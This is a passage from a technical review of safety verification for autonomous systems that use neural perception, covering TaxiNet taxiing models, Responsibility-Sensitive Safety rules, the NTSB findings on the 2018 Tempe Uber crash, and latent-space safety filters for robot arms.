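Lighting is a persistent cause of errors in the TaxiNet data. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the images into bright and dark sets and found that heading accuracy was 91.25% in the bright set but only 53.87% in the dark one. They built a separate table for each set and calculated the worst-case chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight. That chance was 3.0% if the light stayed bright and 55.1% if it stayed dark. A model that redraws the lighting at every step gave 30.7%, which is not accurate for either condition.

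Engineers could use these figures to restrict taxiing to bright conditions. However, each table still treats errors as independent within its lighting condition, so the model does not account for a patch of glare that lasts several frames on a bright day.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for when the order of conditions is unknown. If the chance of failure in any one stretch is at most ε, whatever its lighting, then the chance of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule requires that the aircraft's likely positions at the end of each stretch meet the starting condition for the next. With ε = 5% and ten stretches, the bound is about 40%, although the true risk may be much lower.

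### Deriving the condition that perception must meet

Engineers can also avoid using error frequencies by working out which sequences of estimates are safe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does this for the taxiing aircraft.

The method starts with a model of the controller and the aircraft in which perception may return any estimate at any time. It finds every sequence that ends in a failure state, then works backwards to the last point where a different estimate could have prevented the failure. Forbidding exactly the estimates that led to failure from these points gives the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the aircraft safe. Perception that violates this assumption can lead to a failure.

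Take an aircraft that is 2.7 to 8 m right of the centreline and pointing 12 to 35 degrees to the right. In this model, it must turn left immediately. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- right of the centreline and pointing right, which is correct
- right of the centreline and pointing straight
- near the centreline and pointing right

A tester should therefore accept any of the three. Assuming position and heading errors are independent, the paper's error frequencies imply that TaxiNet's estimate is exactly correct on 31% of images in this situation and acceptable on 74%. The remaining 26% still rule out a proof of safety, but they point to a specific fault that engineers can fix.

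The researchers also derive a second, stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates, so it can serve as a runtime monitor during operation, when the true position is unknown. The monitor has only seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. The researchers used PRISM to confirm that the modelled aircraft never reaches a failure state if the monitor can stop it.

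The monitor can do this without the true position because the model has a known starting point and no randomness in its motion, so the estimates determine the commands and therefore the aircraft's path. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach without failing. In effect, the monitor tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning, so a gust of wind or a slipping tyre could make it lose track.

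With TaxiNet's error frequencies, the chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft also approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Stopping is reasonable on a taxiway but not in flight.

### Intervals in place of single frequencies

TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the table gives this error a probability of zero. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their failure probabilities, but the software could not get past a four-step horizon in two hours, even after they removed the errors that never occurred in the data.

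Ignoring this uncertainty can give a misleading result. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested an emergency-braking system in CARLA. The car started 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. They then tried to use detection frequencies at different distances to predict the chance of avoiding a crash. A model that used the raw frequencies gave a range that excluded the true probability at every cell size they tested.

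Their own model uses a confidence interval for each range of distances. The detection rate also changes within a range, since an obstacle at 20 m is easier to detect than one at 25 m, so the model widens the interval to account for this. The resulting predictions contained the true probability at every cell size. The proof assumes that a fitted curve captures how much the detection rate changes within each range. The researchers found this to be largely true in their tests but did not prove it.

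Peper and colleagues, whose four equations describe the loop from sensing to motion, also use intervals. They place the system in each cell of its state space, collect images and count the errors in the estimates. If 5 of 100 estimates in a cell have a certain error, the 95% confidence interval for that error's probability runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The model includes every probability in that range, and the model checker uses the combination that makes success least likely. They also add a way to check whether the model still fits when the environment changes.

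The result is an interval Markov decision process, which allows for uncertainty about the error rate but caps it at 11.3% per frame. It therefore can't represent a case where a low sun makes the network wrong on every frame for several seconds.

### How the nested guarantee works

The guarantee has three parts, each with its own probability:

- **1 − α** is the confidence that the intervals contain the true error probabilities in the original environment. It allows for an unlucky sample of training images.
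- **1 − β** is a lower bound on the chance that a run succeeds, provided that the intervals are right.
- **1 − γ** is the estimated probability that a new environment's error rates also lie inside the intervals.

Suppose 1 − β is 99% and 1 − γ is 78%. There is a 78% chance that the model fits the new environment, and if it does, at least 99% of runs succeed. If it doesn't fit, there is no guarantee. The guaranteed overall chance of success is therefore only 0.78 × 0.99, or about 77%.

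Peper and colleagues estimate 1 − γ using Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution. They first treat every possible set of error rates in a cell as equally likely, then update this distribution with data from the new environment. The estimate for each cell is the share of the updated distribution that lies inside the original intervals. It can be low because the environment has changed or because there are too few new images.

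Wider intervals are more likely to fit a new environment, but they lower the guaranteed chance of success. The width of a perception contract involves a similar trade-off.

The reported numbers are weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem requires the error rates to fit in every cell, but the researchers report the median across cells because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median can stay high even if the model is wrong in nearly half the cells. If each of ten cells independently had a 78% chance of fitting, the chance that all ten fit would be only 8%.

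The confidence 1 − α has a similar problem, because the published algorithm divides α among the possible errors within a cell but not among the cells. With α at 5% and 1,008 cells, about 50 cells could contain a wrong interval. Cleaveland and colleagues avoid this by also dividing α among the cells, which makes the intervals wider.

The first test was a simulated agent that moves towards a waypoint using noisy estimates of its location. For four new datasets from the original environment, 1 − γ was between 65% and 78%. For ten environments in which the estimates had a constant offset, it was zero. These offsets were severe, reducing the success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not be sure whether those environments lay outside the model, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects a slight change.

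Halving the width of the grid cells from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the lower bound on the probability of success from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low bound may therefore come from a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

### A mountain car that starts near the top

The second test is a version of the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb the hill. The controller receives the car's true speed, but a vision network estimates the car's position from an image with added noise. In one example at the test's noise level, the estimate was off by 0.25 units on a track 1.8 units long.

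Peper and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 1,008 cells and collected 100 images in each. They then calculated a lower bound on the chance that the car reaches the goal, at position 0.45, within 200 steps. For the two starting states they report, the bound was 99.91%.

In both states, the car is close to the goal and moving quickly towards it. In one, it is at position 0.2 with a speed of 0.07 per step, the highest the exercise allows. In the other, it is at position 0.3 with a speed of 0.06. Under the exercise's standard equations of motion, the car reaches the goal from either state within four steps, even at full reverse throttle. It would succeed whatever the vision network's estimates were, so these two results provide no evidence that the network is good enough. The difficult part of the task, building up speed in the valley, depends on many more estimates.

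The researchers say their method is hard to scale to systems with complicated motion. As in the taxiing proofs over generated images, rounding to whole cells loosens the bound over a long run, while a finer grid makes the model too large to check. The mountain car model already has about 23,000 transitions.

They also checked how well the model fits 50 new episodes. These had the same level of image noise as the training data, so the check did not test the mountain car in a changed environment.

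## Road-vehicle planning rules and the Tempe crash: proofs that assume correct perception

The taxiing and mountain-car models include perception errors in the safety calculation itself. In much of the formal work on road vehicles, engineers instead first prove that the planning rules are safe for a car that perceives its surroundings correctly, then separately estimate how often it doesn't. The best-known rules of this kind, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

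The RSS rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can still be in one, because a car hemmed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

### The safe following distance

The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. RSS assumes a worst case in which the front car, travelling at speed u, suddenly brakes at a rate of up to B. The rear car, travelling at v, takes a response time ρ to react and may still be accelerating at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

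d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values of ρ, a, b and B. As an illustration, let both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

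d = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 m.

If the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer applies. A higher B makes this less likely but lengthens the required gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the required gap is 54 m, the same as if that car were already standing still. Normal traffic could not flow with gaps that long.

### Why a car that follows the rule causes no collision

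Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond properly, which means accelerating at no more than a during the response time and then braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof is by induction over the drive. Suppose the gap is safe now. Before any collision, the gap must first shrink to d. The proper response prevents a collision from then on, because d allows for the worst case. The response ends when the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car may set off only once the gap is safe. In both cases the next stretch of driving begins with a safe gap, so the same argument applies.

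With several vehicles nearby, the car computes a limit for each one and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these limits never conflict, and they extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the part of the argument that covers motion along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

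### What a wrong speed does to the distance

The proof treats v, u and the gap as true values. A car can measure its own speed at the wheels, but it has to sense the speed of the car in front. Suppose the sensors report 20 m/s and the rear car keeps the 29.4 m that this speed requires:

| True speed of the front car | Gap required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 29.4 m | none |
| 18 m/s | 34.1 m | 4.8 m |
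| 15 m/s | 40.3 m | 10.9 m |
| 0 m/s | 54.4 m | 25.0 m |

A shortfall often does no harm, because the front car may never brake at full force. In the last row, though, the rear car would need 35 m to stop even if it didn't accelerate and braked at 8 m/s² after its half-second delay.

The simplest remedy is to plan for the slowest speed consistent with the reading. If the sensor is accurate to within 2 m/s, the required gap at a reading of 20 m/s is 34.1 m. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) generalises this idea. Designers write rules for the true state, and the method then searches for actions that are safe in every state the estimate allows. Like a perception contract, this restores the proof as long as the error bound holds. It doesn't help when the sensors miss a vehicle entirely, because there is no reading to adjust.

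### When perception is good enough

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first assume a "utopic sensing state", a faithful description of the world. They then treat sensing errors differently depending on whether the errors affect comfort or safety.

For comfort, they judge an error by its effect on the car's decision. Let Q(s, a) rate how good action a is in the true situation s, and let π choose the action with the highest rating. The car perceives ŝ instead of s, so it takes the action π(ŝ). Perception is adequate if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

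Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call perception "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory, when the action chosen from it is nearly always nearly as good as the best one. Their example is a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 m ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately, but if it is at the roadside, the car can carry on. A position error of 5 m, only 3.3% of the distance, can make the car mistake one case for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways position in lane widths.

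This definition resembles a perception contract because it tolerates errors that don't matter. But a contract must hold at every step for its safety proof to work, whereas this definition allows a fraction δ of decisions to be arbitrarily bad. That is acceptable if the bad decisions only make the ride jerky, but not if they result from failing to detect a pedestrian.

The safety target is therefore at most one accident per billion hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish a miss, where the system classifies a dangerous situation as safe, from a ghost, where it classifies a safe situation as dangerous. Ghosts matter too, because braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. Testing the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours, so they propose building several subsystems and combining their outputs.

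### Two votes out of three

Suppose three subsystems each classify a situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. Each subsystem misses a danger with probability p. The majority misses it only if at least two subsystems do. If failures are independent, a given pair fails together with probability p². There are three pairs, so the majority misses the danger with probability at most 3p². The exact value is 3p² − 2p³, because adding up the pairs counts a failure of all three subsystems three times instead of once.

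With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, 3p² is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same calculation for ghosts brings the total to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the target. Each subsystem can be tested separately with about 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by assuming that a pair fails together with probability at most cp², which changes the bound to 3cp². This looks lenient, but a modest c requires almost complete independence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that if the failures of two subsystems have a correlation r, the probability of a joint failure is about

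rp + p².

With p = 10⁻⁵ and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹⁰, so c is about 1,000. The majority then misses dangers at no less than 100 times the target rate. Keeping c at 2 would require a correlation of about 0.00001.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for pairs of networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the two networks on different images lowered the correlation, but giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Showing networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions, to simulate different sensors, lowered it more, but the networks were still far from independent. These are toy tasks, and the researchers caution that the results don't transfer directly to cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). They also make the more general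 statistical point that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors fail for different reasons. Radar works in bad weather, but metal objects can cause it to make errors, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make a camera miss objects and a lidar detect objects that aren't there. This is a good argument for mixing sensors, but it doesn't justify a specific value of c. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) lists several faults that can affect all three sensor types, including dirt on their covers, vibration that shifts their relative positions, and lost or misordered data.

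Glare is a shared cause of error for subsystems that rely on cameras. If two of the three votes come from cameras facing the same low sun, they provide little more evidence than one vote would, and the glare may last many frames. An unusual object can also be a shared cause of error, even when every sensor works perfectly, because networks trained on similar examples may all misinterpret it.

### Standards and practice

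Mobileye still presents RSS as the basis of its driving policy and measures perception failures separately. Its website describes two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each builds a full model of the surroundings. The company multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing a critical object, which is correct only if the misses are independent. This calculation also requires the car to respond to a detection by either channel. The two channels' false detections then add up, because there is no majority vote to filter them out.

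RSS also influenced IEEE 2846, a technology-neutral standard published by the engineering association IEEE (2022). It sets out the minimum assumptions that safety models for automated driving must consider. Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* names RSS as one of several pieces of research behind the standard. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), a guide to applying the standard followed in April 2025, and an amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and types of road user. The report lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, but not Mobileye.

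The guide concerns the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as the braking limit B in RSS. Agreeing on these values would settle a dispute about what counts as reasonable caution. But a car that plans with all the agreed values can still keep too short a gap if its sensors report the wrong speed.

### Changing classifications in the seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

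| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
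| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

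Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. At 5.2 seconds, for example, it could not determine a speed. Two positions a second apart should have shown that Herzberg was crossing, since someone walking at a typical 1.4 m/s would have moved 1.4 m sideways. Instead, the software predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object that it consistently classed as a pedestrian, and it never classed her as one.

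When the software recognised the emergency, she was about 22 m away. The design limited braking to 7 m/s², and stopping from that speed at that rate takes about 27 m. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. After the delay, the software was designed to brake fully only if that could still prevent the collision. Full braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

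### What the crash does and doesn't say about proofs

The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar and lidar had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, so this was a miss only in the RSS sense, meaning that a dangerous situation was judged safe. The planner worked as designed, but its inputs misdescribed the world. Continuing to drive would have been reasonable if Herzberg had been a stationary object beside the lane or a bicycle moving along the next lane.

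The Tempe crash also shows that three types of sensor do not necessarily give three independent classifications. Uber's software fused lidar, radar and camera data to classify each object, so one wrong classification affected everything downstream. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises this kind of design because the sensors' views overlap but the subsystems are not independent.

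RSS might have avoided part of the problem. It assumes limits on how far a road user could reasonably move instead of predicting where they want to go, so it wouldn't have needed a rule about where pedestrians cross. But it still needs each road user's position and speed, and it uses different assumptions for pedestrians and vehicles. With the same inputs, a planner that followed RSS might also have carried on for several seconds, and its proof would still have been correct. About a week after the crash, RSS co-creator Shashua wrote in Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that detecting and classifying objects is itself a challenging task.

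Uber's planner had no formal proof, so the crash is not an example of a proof failing. Perception was also only one of several failures. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by a video streaming on her phone. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. The investigators also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had switched it off.

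Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Because the simulation tested the updated software as a whole, it doesn't show whether keeping the earlier positions alone would have saved her.

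## Robot arms: safety filters that act on a world model's latent state

The planning rules for road vehicles need the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and engineers agree on what those numbers mean. There is no such agreed set of variables for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets fall out depends on how the bag creases, where its contents lie and how sharply the gripper pulls. Although nobody can write equations for all of this, anyone can tell from a picture whether there are sweets on the table.

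In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter from judgements of this kind. A safety filter runs alongside the person or learned policy controlling the robot and overrides commands that would lead to a failure. Theirs is a latent safety filter because it works on a world model's latent state. This world model predicts how the latent features will change after a command, whereas those in the braking benchmark generated images for a verifier.

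### From camera images to an override

The researchers build and use the filter in four steps:

1. Learn a world model from recorded images and commands. An encoder turns the current images into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and a command a.
2. Mark failures. People label the images in which something has already gone wrong, and a classifier ℓ learns to output negative values for the corresponding latent states.
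3. Learn a value function V, which should be negative wherever failure has become unavoidable, together with a fallback policy that picks the safest command. Both learn from sequences that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more.
4. Filter each command. The world model predicts the latent state that the command would produce. If V is above a small threshold there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

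The value function should satisfy

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

Just after the gripper yanks the bag upwards by its closed end, nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 1. But every available command leads to a spill, where V is −1, so V is already −1 for the yanked bag. A bag at rest can stay at rest, so V remains 1. The filter therefore blocks the yank and allows the bag to stay at rest.

This equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. When the equations of motion are known and the state has only a few variables, a computer can solve the equation on a grid, and the solution guarantees safety for that model. The latent state in the sweets experiment has 98,304 numbers, far too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning. The encoder, the prediction network, the classifier,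 the value function and the fallback policy may each be wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds. They say that their implementation lacks formal assurances.

### A simulated car, toppling blocks and a bag of Skittles

To measure the effect of the approximations, the researchers started with a problem that can be solved on a grid. A simulated car moving at 1 m/s has to steer around a round obstacle, and the filter receives an image and the car's heading. The filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The learned fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states in which the exact controller guarantees safety. A policy trained by the same method on the car's true position avoided it from 246, so using images led to only six more failures.

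In a harder simulation, an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. It may push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier marked a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

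The sweets experiment used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of a clean lift and 150 of a spill. The researchers produced a policy that would reliably make mistakes by training it on demonstrations with a bag sealed on the inside, which people could safely lift by the closed end. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 with it, and three of those 4 runs lost only one Skittle each. The filter also didn't interfere with a good policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

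The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance, but that the prediction network had not learned how a stiffer bag moves.

The fallback policy only maximises safety, so it may keep the bag on the table, which prevents a spill but doesn't complete the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) instead search for the smallest change to the command that stops V from falling too fast. This requires V to decline gradually as danger approaches, but the output of a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels jumps at the boundary. They prove that the limit on how steeply V can change is proportional to the steepness of the classifier, so they train a smoother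 classifier. They also train V on commands from the task policy, because V has to evaluate those commands in use. On a real arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

### Hazards missing from the training data

A world model's predictions are least reliable where it has no training data, and the errors can make a hazard look harmless. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car and a forbidden region that no training drive had entered. When they gave the world model commands that steer the car into this region, the predicted car jumped out and reappeared somewhere safe. A value function trained on such sequences learns to rate driving into the region as safe.

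Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy removed all right turns from their car's training data, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This excess caution reduces performance, whereas an unseen hazard can cause an accident.

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, adds a group of five or ten small networks that all predict the next latent state. They tend to agree on familiar transitions, because the training data constrain them, and to disagree elsewhere. The method measures their disagreement u in a way that discounts randomness which every network predicts. It then replaces the classifier's output with

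min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. A transition with u above ε therefore counts as a failure, and the value function learns to avoid it in advance.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a value that new examples from the same source will exceed with at most a chosen probability. In the block task below, it ensures that at least 95% of familiar runs have no more than 5% of their steps flagged. This guarantee limits false alarms but not the share of unfamiliar hazards that the filter misses, and a threshold too high to flag anything would also satisfy it. Seo and colleagues had no labelled sample of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on, and they describe the guarantee as covering only one component of the filter.

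The evidence for the remedy is therefore experimental. In the simulated block task, an arm removes the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. The researchers tried this task with a policy trained by reinforcement learning and with another trained to imitate demonstrations. They also replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had made a real arm collapse a Jenga tower.

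| | No filter | Original latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning policy: failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Reinforcement-learning policy: unfinished | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Imitation policy: failed | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Imitation policy: unfinished | 4% | 7% | 28% |
| Jenga replays: tower collapsed | – | 82% | 8% |

The imitation policy had more failures with the original filter than with no filter. A fallback policy trained on over-optimistic predictions can itself choose dangerous commands. UNISafe avoided most of these failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

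UNISafe helps less when there is more training data. In another test with the simulated car, the training set contained 1,000 cautious drives and a varying number of random ones. With 10 random drives, the original filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 79%, compared with 93% for UNISafe. With 1,000 random drives, both reached 97%.

If the networks disagree too much even about the fallback command, Seo and colleagues propose that the robot halt and ask for help. Halting is sensible for an arm next to a Jenga tower, but less so for one holding a pan over a hotplate.

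### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Disagreement among the networks reveals an error only if they make different errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated car's track, which made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks still made similar predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

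Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. Recent differences set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest value of V it finds inside the ball. This resembles the lane-keeping correction that steered for the riskiest state consistent with an estimate. On the slippery patch, the differences rose immediately, and the filter intervened early enough to avoid the obstacle.

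They also tested it in 480 runs on a real Franka arm, which had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier filter. In a simulated task where a vase must not fall over, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers changed the model's timing or delayed its images. But UNISafe often stalled, and Cao and Bansal's filter completed more runs.

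The method's theorem limits the share of steps in which the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball. With the settings for the real arm, the limit over T steps is 20% + 25% + 17/T, which is 62% over 100 steps, or about seven seconds. This limit holds with a probability of only 75%, provided that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal say that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. It also needs the error to show up in the images in time.

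### Heat and hidden rice

Some facts that matter for safety do not appear in a camera image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two problems this causes. In an estimation gap, the sensors do not reveal whether a failure is happening now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but do not reveal that one is about to happen.

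In an experiment on an estimation gap, a Franka arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72°C, and an infrared camera can measure its temperature but a colour camera can't. The unfiltered policy leaves the pan on the hotplate, so the filter has to lift it. A filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only the colour camera lifted it in 3 of 20.

In one simulation, a vehicle stands on a hot area, and colour images show burn damage only after it has driven off. With both colour and infrared images, the learned fallback policy drives away before the vehicle overheats. With colour images alone, the classifier never marks a failure on the hot area, so the policy learns to keep the vehicle there, where it burns without the damage showing in the images.

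In the experiment on the prediction gap, a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera clearly shows spilled grains but not the bottle's contents, so a touch sensor in the gripper provides information about them. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the command sequences that caused a spill. The model that also used touch made this mistake once.

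### Measuring what the sensors leave out

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. For estimation gaps, they use the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | X) is what remains after the observation. Dividing by H(Y) gives a score from 0, where the observation reveals nothing, to 1, where it settles the question. The researchers estimate a lower bound by fitting a simple linear classifier to the encoder's output, so a low score, like Audi's failed characterizer for adjacent traffic, doesn't prove that the information is missing.

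The classifier scored 0.22 with colour images of the wax and 0.80 with infrared images. The ordinary accuracy figures are much closer, at 87% and 97%, because a classifier can score well by predicting "safe" nearly every time.

In the rice task, colour images scored 0.96 because the label depends on visible grains. The other diagnostic is needed to find the prediction gap. In it, the world model receives three steps of history, predicts the next 16 without further images, and classifies the outcome. Overall results for rice were almost identical with and without touch, but when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time. In the wax task, the model with infrared was right in about 94% of disagreements.

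### Extra sensors in training, and a stricter threshold

Kim and colleagues found that having an infrared camera only during training can be enough to teach the robot how to respond. They trained a world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too. Using a filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera.

The colour images still did not reveal the temperature, and their information score stayed low, at 0.15, but predictions of how commands affect heat improved. The fallback policy learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the filter still could not time the lift precisely. It stepped in at an average of about 67°C, converted from the brightness of the infrared image, with a standard deviation of 4°C, so it would often lift the wax too soon for a cook who needed it at 70°C. The filter that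 had an infrared camera in use stepped in at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C.

For the rice, the researchers kept the world model and changed the threshold. Their controller predicts the outcome of the next 16 commands and holds still if the highest predicted spill probability reaches the threshold. To set it, they recorded 50 spills and took the sixth-lowest probability that the model had predicted for them. If new spills resemble the recorded ones, the controller should let through at most 12% of the command sequences that cause a spill. The threshold was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the camera-only model.

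| Model | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs. Calibration gave both controllers the same spill rate, close to the target, but the camera-only controller achieved it by blocking nearly every pour. It blocked pours from an empty bottle almost as often as pours from a full one, so it had barely learned to distinguish them.

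The guarantee on a calibrated threshold also covers only the quantity used to calibrate it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user define a new failure during operation by supplying a picture of it. Its conformal guarantee covers the similarity between two latent states, but the filter applies the resulting threshold to the learned value function, assuming that the value function's errors are small.

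### A visible obstacle that the encoder leaves out

The encoder may discard a hazard even when the camera shows it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) simulates a planner pushing a ball through a maze that contains a block. The block is visible in the images, but the world model's encoder learned to predict the next latent state and the push that produced it, and its latent state hardly reflected the block's position.

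The researchers tested safety filters on 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. A filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so it was wrong about one scene in each pair. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training raised the latent-state filter's result from 0% to only 10% of pairs.

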